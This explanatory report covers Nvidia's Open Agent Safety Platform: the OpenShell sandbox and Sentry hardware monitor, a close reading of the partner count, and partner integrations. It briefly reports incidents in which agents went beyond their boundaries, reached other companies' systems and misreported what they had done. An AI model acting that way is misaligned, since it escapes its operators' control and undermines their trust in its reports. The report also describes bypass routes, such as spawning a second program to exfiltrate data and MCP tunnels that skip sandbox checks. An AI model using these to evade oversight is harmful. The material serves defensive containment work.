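# The companies behind Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform: who they are, what they contribute, and how the press described the launch

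## What Nvidia launched in September 2026

On 28 September 2026, Nvidia, the American company best known for its AI chips, launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, a set of software and hardware designs for keeping AI agents within limits their operators set. The platform has two parts, OpenShell and Sentry. OpenShell is a runtime, the software layer in which a program runs. It places each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, credentials, tools and networks the agent can reach, and enforces a policy, the operator's written rules on what the agent may access and do. Sentry is a monitor that runs on separate hardware and can isolate an agent that breaks those rules. Nvidia said at the launch that more than 100 companies were already working with the platform. The possible meanings of "working with" depend on what the two parts do and how finished each was at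 the time.

### Why put the limits outside the agent

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and a goal, which takes actions such as running code or using a network with little human direction. The model cannot act alone, so a second program, called the harness, sends it the goal and the record so far, carries out the action the model proposes, and returns the result for the next round. This loop can run for hours, during which the agent may download code, build new tools or start other agents to share the work. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding tools that fit the definition of a harness in *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, a guide by Nvidia's AI safety and security teams.

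An operator can forbid certain actions in the prompt, the model's developer can train it to refuse others, and the harness can pause for confirmation. Nvidia's teams call these behavioural controls, which influence what an agent is likely to do but don't strictly limit what it can do. Infrastructure controls set strict limits by restricting access. An agent with no password for the payroll system and no network route to it cannot open the payroll, whatever the model outputs. Nvidia also avoids relying on the harness because developers increasingly build harnesses for others to modify, which makes them poorly suited to enforcing guarantees.

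Nvidia uses the term "agent drift" for an agent's departure from its operator's original instructions, which need not involve malice. *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* (Abinaya, 2026) reports that the company attributes drift to ambiguous prompts, bugs, long-running tasks, missing tools and policy restrictions. The last two are limits on the agent, and an agent blocked by either may try another route. A restriction that exists only as an instruction can therefore lead to the behaviour it forbids.

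The launch followed a run of incidents in the summer of 2026. Within a few weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, each reported agents that had gone beyond their intended boundaries, in some cases reaching the open internet or other companies' systems. Nvidia's technical blog post on the launch, *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (2026), adds that some of the agents misreported what they had done. The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026) linked the launch to one of the cases, a breach at the AI company Hugging Face. Nvidia acknowledges in its guide that the agents in these incidents were running with reduced model safeguards. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what a capable agent can do when little besides its environment restrains it than of how agents behave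 in ordinary business use.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a retailer runs an agent that answers customers' questions about deliveries. The agent needs to read one database, which holds the orders, and contact one web service, the courier's tracking page. A customer asks where a parcel is.

Before the question arrives, someone at the retailer writes a policy stating that the agent may read the orders database and send tracking queries to the courier, and may do nothing else. OpenShell's policy prover checks this policy by formal verification, which uses mathematical proof instead of trial runs. Nvidia (2026) explains in *How NVIDIA OpenShell Reference Architecture Secures and Governs AI Agent Workloads at Scale* that the prover tests whether a policy's permissions stay within a ceiling that the organisation has defined. If the retailer's ceiling bars customer-service agents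 from payment records, a policy that gave one access would fail. In an account of the launch, Abinaya writes that OpenShell checks that the policy aligns with the operator's intent. That claims more than a prover of this kind can support, because it can only compare one set of written permissions with another and cannot take account of intentions that nobody wrote down.

Next, OpenShell's gateway, which manages policies and the lifecycle of each sandbox, creates a sandbox, and the harness starts inside it. This order means that the harness, its tools and any code the model runs are inside the sandbox from the start. If the sandbox were just another tool, an agent that was already running could choose not to use it. The sandbox restricts files and processes at the kernel level. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and a program must go through it to open a file or start another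 program. If the agent starts subagents, each gets its own runtime, with an upper limit on its permissions.

When the customer's question comes in, the harness sends it to the model to get a first step. In Nvidia's full hardware design, the agent runs on a Vera CPU and can reach the model only through a BlueField-4, one of Nvidia's data processing units (DPUs). A DPU handles network and storage traffic separately from the main processor. Sentry runs on the BlueField-4. This is a strong position for a monitor because the agent consults its model at every round of the loop. The monitor can observe each round, and an agent that loses access to its model has no source of next steps.

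The model proposes looking up the order. The harness issues the query, and OpenShell's supervisor, which runs separately from the sandbox, checks it against the policy before it goes out. The supervisor also mediates access to credentials, so the agent can query the database without holding a password it could leak. An earlier Nvidia post, *How Autonomous AI Agents Become Secure by Design With NVIDIA OpenShell*, describes an engine that evaluates each action by the program making it and by its destination, method and path. The retailer could thus let the agent fetch a tracking record from the courier but block a request to the same courier to redirect the parcel. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an agent can request more access than its policy allows, and that a person can approve or reject the request.

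Sentry is there in case this software fails. OpenShell runs on the same machine as the agent, and if an intruder or the agent gains control of that machine, the operator can no longer rely on the software there. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (Nvidia, 2026) describes two main tools. DOCA Tower is a proxy that relays the agent's traffic, decrypting it, inspecting it in both directions and checking the agent's requests against access rules. DOCA Argus reads the memory of the environment in which the agent runs, to help check whether the software there is what the operator approved. Specialised AI models also classify the agent's messages to look for drift. If Sentry finds a violation, it can quarantine or stop the agent, and it keeps a tamper-evident record on the DPU. Nvidia calls this arrangement out-of-band because the monitor runs on a system that the agent cannot reach, although the agent's traffic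 still passes through the monitor.

Some of this predates September. *vera bluefield 4 stx*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, lists DOCA Argus among the features of a BlueField-4 product that Nvidia launched on 31 May 2026. The page describes the method more plainly than Nvidia does. The DPU inspects file traffic, network traffic and the host's memory, then either alerts an outside security system or denies the request itself. Much of what the September launch added was the combination of DOCA Argus with OpenShell and a name for that combination.

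Neither component can fix a bad policy. Suppose the agent sends the customer somebody else's address from the orders database. It hasn't opened a forbidden file or contacted a forbidden site, so it passes every policy check. Sentry's classifiers might flag the message, but they only estimate, so they will miss some errors. Nvidia concedes that this kind of enforcement makes outcomes repeatable for a given policy, but the policy can still be wrong.

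Nvidia says that Sentry can isolate an agent "in milliseconds", and Mascellino attributes the figure to the company. Nvidia's summary of the October design counts this time from the detection of a violation, so it excludes detection itself. Detection presumably takes almost no time for a request to a forbidden address, and much longer for drift that shows only over many messages. Gibson (2026), in *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents*, also relays a claim that Sentry on BlueField-4 raises agent capacity by up to 20%. That figure measures how many agents a system can support, not how well it contains them.

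### The five principles and the web browser

Nvidia's launch post bases the design on five principles, which a machine-written summary at the head of the post lists in brief. Spelled out a little, they are:

1. Policy should be verifiable, so that an operator can check the rules before relying on them.
2. Enforcement should be out-of-band, beyond the agent's reach.
3. The operator should control the path to the model.
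4. An agent's authority should scale with the visibility of its reasoning.
5. AI laboratories, the enterprises that deploy agents and the makers of hardware share responsibility for safety.

The principle about authority and reasoning appears to mean that operators should expand an agent's powers only as far as they can understand why it acts as it does. Nvidia's security guide has a similar graded scheme. A coding agent that works on disposable data needs a restricted network and a session recording, while an agent that changes live business systems needs access limited to the task, independent checks and human approval for high-impact actions. The retailer's delivery agent falls somewhere between, since it reads live data but doesn't change it.

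Shared responsibility also limits Nvidia's role. In the example, the retailer writes the policy, the model's developer remains responsible for how the model behaves, and Nvidia supplies the system that applies the rules.

Nvidia explains the approach by comparing agents with the web of the 1990s, when a website could run harmful code on a visitor's computer or steal data from it. Engineers responded with encrypted connections, the lock icon that marks a safe connection and, most importantly, isolation. Browsers confined each page to its own sandbox so that a rogue page could not infect the rest of the machine. Nvidia says the web became safe because browsers began treating the code in pages as untrusted, not because developers promised to behave well, and it wants runtimes to treat agents the same way.

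The browser comparison is good on the main point, that untrusted code should not control its own confinement, but it is weaker on how much access the confined code needs. A web page can do most of its work with almost no access to the visitor's computer, so a browser can refuse nearly everything by default. An agent is useful because its operator gives it a database, a credential and the ability to act. A sandbox can narrow that access but cannot remove it without making the agent useless, so Nvidia's design depends heavily on the quality of the policy. Another difference is that a browser protects a user from code that strangers wrote, while OpenShell confines an agent that the operator has chosen to run.

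Nvidia also argues in the post, based on the browser's history, that security allowed the internet to speed up. Its answer to the debate that followed the summer's incidents is to work faster on safety. That may be right, though one would expect this conclusion from a company that sells the hardware on which agents run. And that history doesn't establish whether containment for agents will arrive early enough, relative to the damage.

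### What was ready at launch

People could already download OpenShell. Nvidia had described it as an early preview, but by 28 September, according to Mascellino, the company was calling it broadly available as open source, with a version on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Mascellino describes Sentry as an optional layer that uses BlueField-4 hardware, and he lists only OpenShell and related "skills" as available software. Nvidia's launch post captions its diagram of OpenShell and Sentry together as a "Reference Design", meaning a blueprint from which other companies can build rather than a finished product. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform обеспечит безопасное использование ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian account of the press release, also divides the platform into open-source software and a reference architecture. A photo caption in The Straits Times blurs this difference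 by referring to two open-source software tools. A company "working with the platform" that autumn could have been running OpenShell for months, while any work with Sentry was probably still planning or testing.

On 21 October, at its GTC conference in Berlin, Nvidia put both parts into a larger blueprint, the OpenShell Reference Architecture, which also covers the Vera Rubin systems that run the models. *英伟达发布OpenShell参考架构，称可毫秒级阻止AI智能体越权* (2026), a Chinese report from 凤凰网, describes the architecture as available from that day. This means that builders could follow the blueprint, but it does not establish that any customer had Sentry in service.

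On 1 December, *NVIDIA and US Technology Leaders Make Agents Faster and Safer* (Nvidia, 2026) listed the AI search company Perplexity and the business-software company ServiceNow among the American firms that had adopted OpenShell. But *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026), posted on Nvidia's own blog the same day, said that OpenShell "is coming to" Perplexity's Portable Computer and ServiceNow's Arc desktop agent. Both companies may use OpenShell elsewhere, but it was not yet integrated into those two products.

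## Which companies are counted among the more than 100

Nvidia's count of "more than 100" companies includes Perplexity and ServiceNow. Nvidia said the companies were "working with" the platform. News reports repeated the number but used other verbs, and the criterion for being counted depends on the verb.

### "Involve", "back", "use" and "launch"

Uko (2026) uses the loosest wording in *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents*, writing that the initiative "involves" over 100 industry partners. The word covers even a company that only let Nvidia display its logo, so the statement is very likely true but gives readers little information.

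"Back" implies slightly more. Abinaya writes that more than 100 organisations back the initiative, and uses "support" in the caption to Nvidia's chart of their logos. Backing a project means publicly approving of it, which a company can do without installing anything.

CoRRiENTE's *NVIDIA、AIエージェント向け安全基盤「Open Agent Safety Platform」発表。100社超が参加* (2026), a Japanese account of the launch, reports that more than 100 partner companies declared they would take part. Read literally, this would mean that each company had made its own commitment, and there would be more than 100 statements to check. But the same article notes that nothing is known about when or how Hitachi, the only Japanese company it finds on Nvidia's partner list, will deploy the platform, and a declaration without a date or plan is hard to distinguish from backing.

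ServerNews makes the strongest claim about actual use. Its account of the press release lists some of the more than 100 organisations it describes as "using" the platform's technologies, which normally means that they are running the software. But ServerNews was condensing an English release into Russian, so the verb may be the translator's rather than Nvidia's.

Even if Nvidia did mean "using", the word could cover very different levels of involvement. Nvidia describes the whole platform as an "open reference system design" on its OpenShell product page, and a company could use a design for months before running anything. Some of the platform's technologies are also older than the platform, including DOCA, the Nvidia software for programming DPUs, on which Sentry is built. A company that already ran DOCA on its network could fit the phrase "using the platform's technologies" without ever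 putting an agent in a sandbox. The phrase would allow Nvidia to count such companies, though there is no sign that it inflated the number this way.

*NVIDIA and over 100 partners launch open AI agent safety platform* (Daws, 2026) presents the partners as launching the platform jointly with Nvidia, which it says is acting "along with over 100 partners". *'People Need To Have Confidence In AI'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports the announcement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and says that Nvidia launched the platform "with" more than 100 partners, including Microsoft and Cisco. "With" could mean that the partners also launched the platform, or that Nvidia launched it and already had partners.

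The second reading fits the evidence better. Nvidia is the only company named in the title of its press release, *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform to Secure Agents From Testing to Deployment*, and both components are Nvidia's own. At least one outside company writes code for OpenShell, as described below, but that doesn't mean 100 companies share responsibility for the result.

Nvidia's phrase "working with" is vague but unlikely to be wrong. "Use" is accurate for some of the companies and unproven for most, and "launch" overstates what nearly all of them did. The figure of more than 100 comes only from Nvidia.

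### Thirty-eight names

ServerNews gives two lists of names. The first has 18 companies with which Nvidia "joined forces" to make AI safer to use, including Anthropic, Dell, the robot maker Figure, HPE, JPMorganChase and SpaceXAI. The second has 22 organisations that it describes as using the platform's technologies, including Accenture, Armadin, Cognition, IBM, Irregular and Siemens. Ten names appear in both lists, so the total is 30.

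The two lists are better read as overlapping selections from one larger group. They don't divide the companies into collaborators in the first and users in the second, because SpaceXAI and Red Hat appear only in the first list, yet ServerNews describes both as using the platform or parts of it. The second list also begins with "among", so it was not meant to be complete.

CoRRiENTE adds eight names: AMD, Arm, CoreWeave, Gecko Robotics, Hitachi, Intel, Lenovo and Oracle. It reports that Gecko Robotics is using the platform to govern AI that controls physical robots, while Hitachi appears only on the partner list. It describes the other six as "participating in the ecosystem". These six are the least certain entries in the total, because that phrase could describe almost any company that does business with Nvidia.

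Together the two accounts name 38 organisations, leaving at least 63 of the "more than 100" unnamed. Nvidia's launch post opens with a chart of its supporters' logos. Readers have to get the remaining names from that chart, which may not include every organisation Nvidia counted.

In the caption to the chart, Abinaya lists five groups: applications, models, infrastructure, chips and energy. The table below sorts the 38 companies by main business and shows the closest of the five groups for each row. The matches are approximate, and Nvidia may have placed some companies in other groups.

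| Line of business | Organisations named | Closest group in Nvidia's chart |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, and the sharing of models | Anthropic, Hugging Face, SpaceXAI | Models |
| AI agents, search and training data | Cognition, OpenClaw, Perplexity, Scale AI | Applications |
| Business software | Palantir, Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow | Applications |
| Software for designing chips and products | Cadence, Dassault Systèmes, Synopsys | Applications |
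| Robotics | Figure, Gecko Robotics | Applications |
| Cloud computing and infrastructure software | CoreWeave, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, Red Hat | Infrastructure |
| Servers and networking | Cisco, Dell, HPE, Lenovo | Infrastructure |
| Processors | AMD, Arm, Intel | Chips |
| Security | Armadin, CrowdStrike, Irregular, Palo Alto Networks | No obvious match |
| Consulting and accounting | Accenture, Deloitte, EY | No obvious match |
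| Industrial equipment | Hitachi, Siemens | No obvious match |
| Banking | JPMorganChase | No obvious match |
| Energy supply | None | Energy |

The empty last row is the oddest result, because Abinaya lists energy providers among the organisations that back the platform. Some of the unnamed companies are therefore presumably energy providers. Of the 38, Hitachi and Siemens come closest, since both make equipment for electricity grids, among many other things. It isn't clear from the label "energy" why such companies are included. They might supply power to the data centres where agents run, or they might want to run agents themselves; CoRRiENTE mentions power and energy infrastructure as a possible setting for the platform. Only companies that want to run agents would have a direct use for OpenShell.

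Ten of the 38 companies fit none of the five groups well. The groups describe the layers of an AI system, from electricity to applications, whereas banks use these systems and consultancies advise on them. Security companies also have no obvious place, which is a little surprising for a safety platform, though Nvidia may have put them under applications.

Most of the 38 are American. The exceptions include SAP and Siemens from Germany, Dassault Systèmes from France, Arm from Britain, Lenovo from China and Hitachi from Japan.

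The total depends on a few counting decisions. Red Hat belongs to IBM, but the table lists them separately, as ServerNews does. Slack belongs to Salesforce, and the two count as one here because CoRRiENTE mentions only Slack where ServerNews lists Salesforce. OpenClaw is an open-source agent project rather than an ordinary company, so "organisations", the word Abinaya and ServerNews use, is more accurate than "companies". Such decisions could change the total by two or three, but not by 60.

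### Names from before and after the launch

Other Nvidia announcements link more companies to OpenShell. On 1 June 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced that Red Hat and Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, were integrating it. Only Red Hat is among the 38. Nvidia's release of 1 December names ten American adopters of OpenShell. Six are among the 38: CrowdStrike, EY, IBM, Palantir, Perplexity and ServiceNow. The other four are Databricks, which makes data software, the model developer Nous Research, the factory-automation company Rockwell Automation and the robotics company Skild AI.

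These five may not all have been in the September count. Canonical may well have been, since its work on OpenShell had begun by then, but the four December names could equally have joined in October or November. Adding all five would bring the list to 43, with at least 58 organisations still missing.

The same December release lists Cloudflare, Fortinet and TrendAI among six security companies whose security models have run faster on Groq 3 LPX, an Nvidia computing system. That result concerns hardware speed and doesn't connect the companies with OpenShell or Sentry, so it isn't a reason to count them among the more than 100.

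### Degrees of involvement

Since "working with" can cover anything from a logo to a finished product, it helps to sort the partners by what the public evidence shows them doing:

- Listed only: Nvidia names the company, and no public account describes what it does with the platform.
- User: the company runs its own agents inside OpenShell or under Sentry.
- Integrator: the company connects a component of the platform to its own product, so that its customers can use the two together.
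- Contributor: the company supplies code or design work to the platform itself.
- Reseller or adviser: the company sells systems built to the platform's design, or helps other organisations to install and run them.

ServerNews and CoRRiENTE describe some activity by seven of the 38 companies and only name the other 31. Anthropic, Cadence, Red Hat, Salesforce and Scale AI are integrators, although CoRRiENTE describes Anthropic's integration as still in progress. Gecko Robotics appears to be a user. SpaceXAI uses the platform with its Grok models and Cursor's coding agents. It could be a user or an integrator, depending on whether the agents inside the sandbox are its own or its customers'.

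The "listed only" label reflects the available evidence, so one announcement can change a company's classification. ServerNews's account of the launch gives only the names of SAP and ServiceNow, but GamesBeat's *Enterprise software companies partner to use Nvidia Agent Toolkit* reports that SAP is embedding OpenShell in the part of its business AI platform that runs agents, and that ServiceNow is using it to secure its desktop agent, Project Arc. Both therefore count as integrators.

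ServiceNow is also an example of how loosely companies use the language of integration. GamesBeat's report, which appears to date from Nvidia's June announcements, describes the work on Project Arc in the past tense, although OpenShell had still not reached Arc in December. The word "integrator" alone doesn't show whether a company has only announced an integration or has one that customers can use.

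Red Hat fits several categories. It builds OpenShell and DOCA into a product called Red Hat AI Factory with NVIDIA, which makes it an integrator and, since it sells that product, arguably a reseller. GamesBeat reports that Red Hat also makes "key contributions" to the open-source OpenShell project, so it is a contributor too. A company can belong to more than one category if there is evidence for each. Red Hat's contributions to OpenShell, for instance, are not evidence that it helped design Sentry.

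Companies that both buy from Nvidia and sell its technology are harder to place. According to the December release, Cisco, for example, runs security models on Nvidia's hardware and, like Dell, HPE and Lenovo, offers servers built on a new Nvidia design. These relationships don't show how far Cisco is involved in the safety platform. A company that sells servers with Nvidia chips is a reseller of the platform only if it sells them as systems that run OpenShell or Sentry.

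AMD and Intel, which compete with Nvidia, could be on the list simply because OpenShell works on their chips. ServerNews reports that the software, being open source, can be adapted to other companies' computing platforms, including those of Arm and Intel, and CoRRiENTE notes that it runs on both Arm processors and the x86 type that AMD and Intel make. Their inclusion therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they endorse Nvidia's approach to safety. A chip company is a contributor if its engineers helped to make the software work on its chips, but is only listed if Nvidia's engineers did everything.

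A company that supplied only a quotation for the press release would also count as "listed only". A quotation from a named executive has some value, because companies are usually careful about what their executives endorse, but it isn't evidence that anybody has run the software. The exception would be a quotation with checkable detail, such as the name of a product or the number of agents in service.

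This distinction matters most for JPMorganChase. ServerNews lists the bank only among the companies with which Nvidia joined forces, and describes no activity by it. A reader who sees its name on a list of organisations "using" the technology could easily assume that it runs its agents inside OpenShell. If a large bank did so, that would be strong evidence that the platform meets strict security requirements.

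Consultancies can use the platform themselves or advise clients on it. Accenture, Deloitte and EY advise other businesses on technology, so one would expect them to recommend or install the platform for clients. The December release lists EY among the adopters of OpenShell, which may mean that EY runs its own agents in it, installs it for clients, or both.

CoRRiENTE reports that Nvidia agreed on 3 September, less than four weeks before the launch, to buy Hugging Face, which runs the main public site for sharing AI models, for about $12.9 billion. Hugging Face had its own reason to care about containment, since it suffered one of the summer's breaches. Including it in the count is not wrong, because it was a separate company when the two agreed the sale. But the sale means that its support for an Nvidia product cannot be independent, whatever work it does on it.

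### OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon

None of these four is among the 38 names or the five from June and December. Nvidia's launch post does mention Amazon, Google and Meta, along with Netflix, but only in a comparison with the early web, as businesses that were able to grow because browsers provided security.

Their absence from the 38 named organisations doesn't prove that they weren't counted, because at least 63 others remain unnamed. But a company that wants to impress readers with its partners usually names the best-known ones first. Nvidia's release named Armadin and Irregular, two small security companies, and it would be strange to include them and leave out Google if Google had signed up. The four were more likely than not outside the count in September.

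The list is least complete among the companies that build the most capable models. It includes Anthropic and SpaceXAI but not OpenAI, Google or Meta. Among the large cloud companies, it includes Microsoft and Oracle but not Amazon or Google.

Lists like this can change quickly. In July, Nvidia and more than 35 companies formed a coalition for open AI security tools. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were missing from it. Two months later, Anthropic, but not OpenAI, was a named partner in the Open Agent Safety Platform.

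According to Nvidia's product page, OpenShell runs open or closed models with the customer's choice of agent and harness. A business can therefore put an agent built on an OpenAI or Google model in the sandbox even if the model's developer does not work with Nvidia on the platform. In that case, the business would lack an integration that the developer had helped build and agreed to maintain.

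## What the companies that build agents contribute

If a business runs someone else's agent in OpenShell without the developer's help, it has to work out which files, credentials and connections the agent needs. A developer that works with Nvidia can do that once for all its customers and also improve OpenShell's shared code. The table covers nine partners that make models, agents or business software, as of early December 2026.

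| Partner | Product concerned | Component | Status | Involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents | OpenShell, BlueField | Shown on stage; self-hosted service in private beta | Integrator |
| Salesforce | Slack, a workplace messaging service | OpenShell | Announced, no release date known | Integrator |
| SAP | Business AI Platform, which runs agents on company data | OpenShell | Announced, no release date known | Integrator, contributor |
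| ServiceNow | Project Arc, a desktop agent | OpenShell | Built, release unclear | Integrator, contributor |
| Perplexity | Portable Computer, an app for agents on the user's own machine | OpenShell | Windows beta due in the first week of December | Integrator |
| Scale AI | Scale GenAI, software for companies and governments | The platform's reference design | Announced, no release date known | Integrator |
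| SpaceXAI | Grok models and Cursor coding agents | Not specified | In use, according to Nvidia's release | Probably a user |
| OpenClaw | OpenClaw, an open-source agent | OpenShell | Runs in OpenShell | Listed only |
| Cognition | None named | None named | Unknown | Listed only |

Most of these entries are based on Nvidia's announcements or news reports about them. The main exception is Anthropic, whose documentation describes its part in the arrangement in some detail.

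### Anthropic: the loop and the sandbox

Claude Managed Agents lets companies run agents on Anthropic's Claude models without building their own harness. Anthropic supplies the harness and sandboxes, handles credentials, and keeps the session history, a record of what an agent has done.

The service separates the harness, the loop that calls Claude and passes on its instructions, from the sandbox in which the agent's code runs. Anthropic calls these the brain and the hands. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) introduced the design in April in response to an engineering problem: harnesses contain assumptions about what a model cannot do, and those assumptions go out of date as models improve. By November the company was presenting the same separation as a security principle. In Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026), the harness, the session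 history and the stored secrets all stay outside the sandbox, so hostile code that an agent runs by mistake can damage the sandbox but cannot reach the secrets.

The separate parts can also run in different places. At first Anthropic ran everything. In May 2026 it began letting customers run the sandboxes on their own machines. Anthropic describes this option as a public beta in *New in Claude Managed Agents*. On 12 November it added a version in which the customer also runs the loop and keeps the history, and only the model may remain elsewhere. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* that this version is a private beta, available only through Anthropic's account team.

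Suppose a bank uses the May arrangement to find out why a nightly report failed. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the technical documentation, gives the sequence:

1. The bank creates a session, and Anthropic puts it in a queue.
2. A worker, which is a program on the bank's own machine, collects the session from the queue. The worker only makes outgoing connections, so the bank doesn't have to open its network to incoming ones.
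3. Claude, running on Anthropic's side, asks to read the report's log file. The worker opens the file and sends the contents back.
4. Claude uses the contents to choose the next step, and the exchange continues until the task is done.

This determines where the agent's code runs, but not what the code may do there. A worker on an ordinary server can read whatever its user account can read. Anthropic warns customers not to keep their main Claude key on the worker's machine, because the agent's tool calls could read it.

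### What OpenShell adds to a Claude sandbox

Red Hat tried to fill this gap in May. *Bringing Claude self-hosted sandboxes to OpenShell on Red Hat AI* explains that Anthropic's arrangement makes the customer responsible for isolation, policy and protecting credentials inside the sandbox. Anthropic's instructions create a container (a standard package for running a program in partial isolation) for each session. Red Hat's engineers replaced each container with an OpenShell sandbox that disappeared when the session ended. This setup ran on a developer's laptop and on a cluster of servers, with no changes to Anthropic's worker.

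In the bank's case, the sandbox would start with no credentials and no access to the network or files. The bank would then allow access to Anthropic's queue and to the folder that holds the logs. If the agent also needed a password for an internal service, OpenShell could add the password to the agent's request as the request left the sandbox.

OpenShell identifies each program making a connection by computing its digital fingerprint, which it checks against the policy. Red Hat gives the example of a rule that lets the agent's main program reach GitHub but stops curl, a common download tool, from doing so. This blocks a simple form of data theft, in which a hijacked agent starts a second program to send data out. It wouldn't stop the main program from uploading the data to GitHub unless the policy also restricted the kinds of requests it could make there.

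Red Hat calls the work an early validation rather than a shipping product. The work is good evidence that the two systems connect, but little evidence of how well the combination resists attack, since the engineers report no attempt to break out of the sandbox.

They also overstate the privacy protection. They say the customer's data and results stay on its own infrastructure and only "sanitized results" return to Anthropic, but they describe no step that does the sanitising. According to Anthropic's documentation, tool inputs and outputs go to Anthropic because the model needs them to decide what to do next, and transcripts remain until the customer deletes them. When the bank's agent opens the log file, Anthropic receives what the agent read. OpenShell can't block that connection without also stopping the agent, which depends on it for instructions. The November version helps by keeping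 the history in the customer's own database, but each request to Claude still has to include whatever the model needs to see.

Another route bypasses the sandbox. Agents often reach outside tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to data and software. Anthropic's loop can call an MCP server inside the customer's network through a tunnel, wherever the sandbox runs. The call doesn't start in the sandbox, so an OpenShell policy there presumably wouldn't check it. The bank could block the sandbox from its customer database but leave the database reachable through a tunnel. Anthropic's documentation also describes having the worker serve those tools instead. The calls then start from the worker, where OpenShell can apply its rules.

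### Where BlueField fits, and what a customer could use

The September announcement went further than Red Hat's test. ServerNews reports that Anthropic's integration covers both OpenShell and BlueField and lets business customers control which resources agents can reach from inside their sandboxes.

How much the BlueField hardware can add probably depends on who runs the agent's loop. Sentry can control an agent because the DPU sits on the machine's only path to the model. In the May arrangement, the customer's machine has no such path, because Anthropic's servers call the model and send the machine only tool requests. A DPU there could inspect and block those requests, but it could not monitor or control the loop itself. In the November version, the loop runs on the customer's machines, so a DPU could monitor its requests to Claude much as Nvidia intended.

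That may be one reason why Nvidia and Anthropic chose the self-hosted version for a demonstration at Nvidia's conference in Washington on 1 December. 杨 (2026), in *英伟达推出OpenShell，并免费开放给行业*, reports that they showed it working with OpenShell and presented the combination as a way for heavily regulated industries to use agents. The account doesn't mention BlueField in the demonstration. It names Anthropic first among "hundreds" of organisations adopting OpenShell. That figure is larger than September's "more than 100", but it covers only OpenShell, not the whole platform.

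Anthropic's documentation for self-hosted sandboxes links to guides from eleven sandbox providers, including Cloudflare and Vercel, but not OpenShell. The documentation allows a worker to run on any sandboxing platform, and Red Hat has published its code, so a customer with capable engineers could have run a worker on OpenShell well before December. This would have been harder for a customer who wanted a supported product. Anthropic contributed a working integration, but few customers could yet use it in the form shown on stage.

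### Salesforce: a request in Slack

ServerNews reports that Salesforce and Nvidia have connected OpenShell to Slack, so that a team can follow its agents' actions and audit events there and approve or refuse their requests for access beyond what their policy allows.

The retailer's delivery agent in the earlier example may track parcels but not redirect them. Suppose a customer writes that she will be away on Thursday and asks for her parcel to go to a neighbour. The agent tries to send the courier a redirection request, but OpenShell blocks it because Nvidia designed the system to deny anything the policy doesn't expressly permit. The agent can't change the policy itself, so it asks for permission to send redirection requests. This appears in the delivery team's Slack channel, where a supervisor reads it. If she approves, the policy widens and the agent tries again; otherwise, the agent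 has to tell the customer that it can't redirect the parcel.

This gives a blocked agent a legitimate next step, so it has less need to look for a way round.

The value of the arrangement depends on what the supervisor knows when she clicks. Permission to redirect this parcel carries little risk, but permission to redirect parcels in general would let the agent, or anyone who tricked it, send any customer's order to any address. The two requests could look similar in a short message. An approver might see something like what Red Hat describes in OpenShell, which groups blocked connections by destination and program and drafts a policy change with a confidence score. Such a draft saves time, but it also encourages people to accept the suggestion.

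A supervisor who receives forty requests a day will also soon approve most of them unread. OpenShell's policy prover could limit the harm if every approved change had to pass it, because even a careless approval couldn't exceed the maximum permissions the retailer had set. ServerNews doesn't make clear whether Slack approvals go through the prover or how long they last. An intruder who takes over the supervisor's Slack account can use it to change permissions too.

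Nvidia's announcement describes a Salesforce integration with OpenShell but not one with Sentry. The integration appears to cover any agent in OpenShell, whether or not Salesforce built it. The announcement gives no release date. Salesforce counts as an integrator based on Nvidia's description, not on Salesforce's own documentation.

### SAP and ServiceNow: agents inside business software

SAP's software holds the accounts, orders and stock records of many large companies, and its Business AI Platform runs agents on that data. In *NVIDIA and SAP Bring Trust to Specialized Agents*, Nvidia describes OpenShell as the security layer for all SAP agents on the platform, including those that customers build in a tool called Joule Studio. SAP customers would therefore get OpenShell's sandbox with the platform.

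Nvidia divides the checking between OpenShell, which covers whether an action can run safely, and Joule Studio's runtime, which covers whether the action should happen at all. For example, if an agent prepares a €40,000 payment to a supplier, OpenShell can check that the policy lets the agent contact the payments system. But it has no information about whether the company has already paid that invoice, or whether a payment of that size needs a manager's signature. SAP's software has this information or can have it.

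This partly addresses a weakness of any sandbox policy, which lets a permitted action through even when the action is a mistake. Someone at the company still has to write the business rule correctly. The two layers may also be less separate than Nvidia's description implies, since GamesBeat reports that OpenShell is inside the Joule Studio runtime.

SAP's engineers also work on OpenShell's code. Their work covers four things that large companies need: making the runtime harder to attack, modelling policies, linking agents to a company's existing staff identity system, and adding points where auditing and governance tools can connect. Nvidia says it runs its own finance and supply chain on SAP's software. As SAP's customer, it has a practical reason to want the integration to work and a commercial reason to speak well of it.

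SAP is both an integrator and a contributor. It is less clear whether customers can use the result, because Nvidia described the embedding in the present tense but said that NemoClaw, its blueprint for building agents, "will be" available in Joule Studio.

ServiceNow makes software that companies use to manage IT requests and other internal work. It has built a desktop agent called Project Arc. An agent on an employee's computer may be able to reach personal files, running programs and saved logins, so limiting its access is important. According to *NVIDIA and ServiceNow Partner on New Autonomous AI Agents for Enterprises*, OpenShell lets a company define what Arc can see, which tools it can use and how each action is contained. ServiceNow pairs OpenShell with AI Control Tower, its product for overseeing a company's AI systems.

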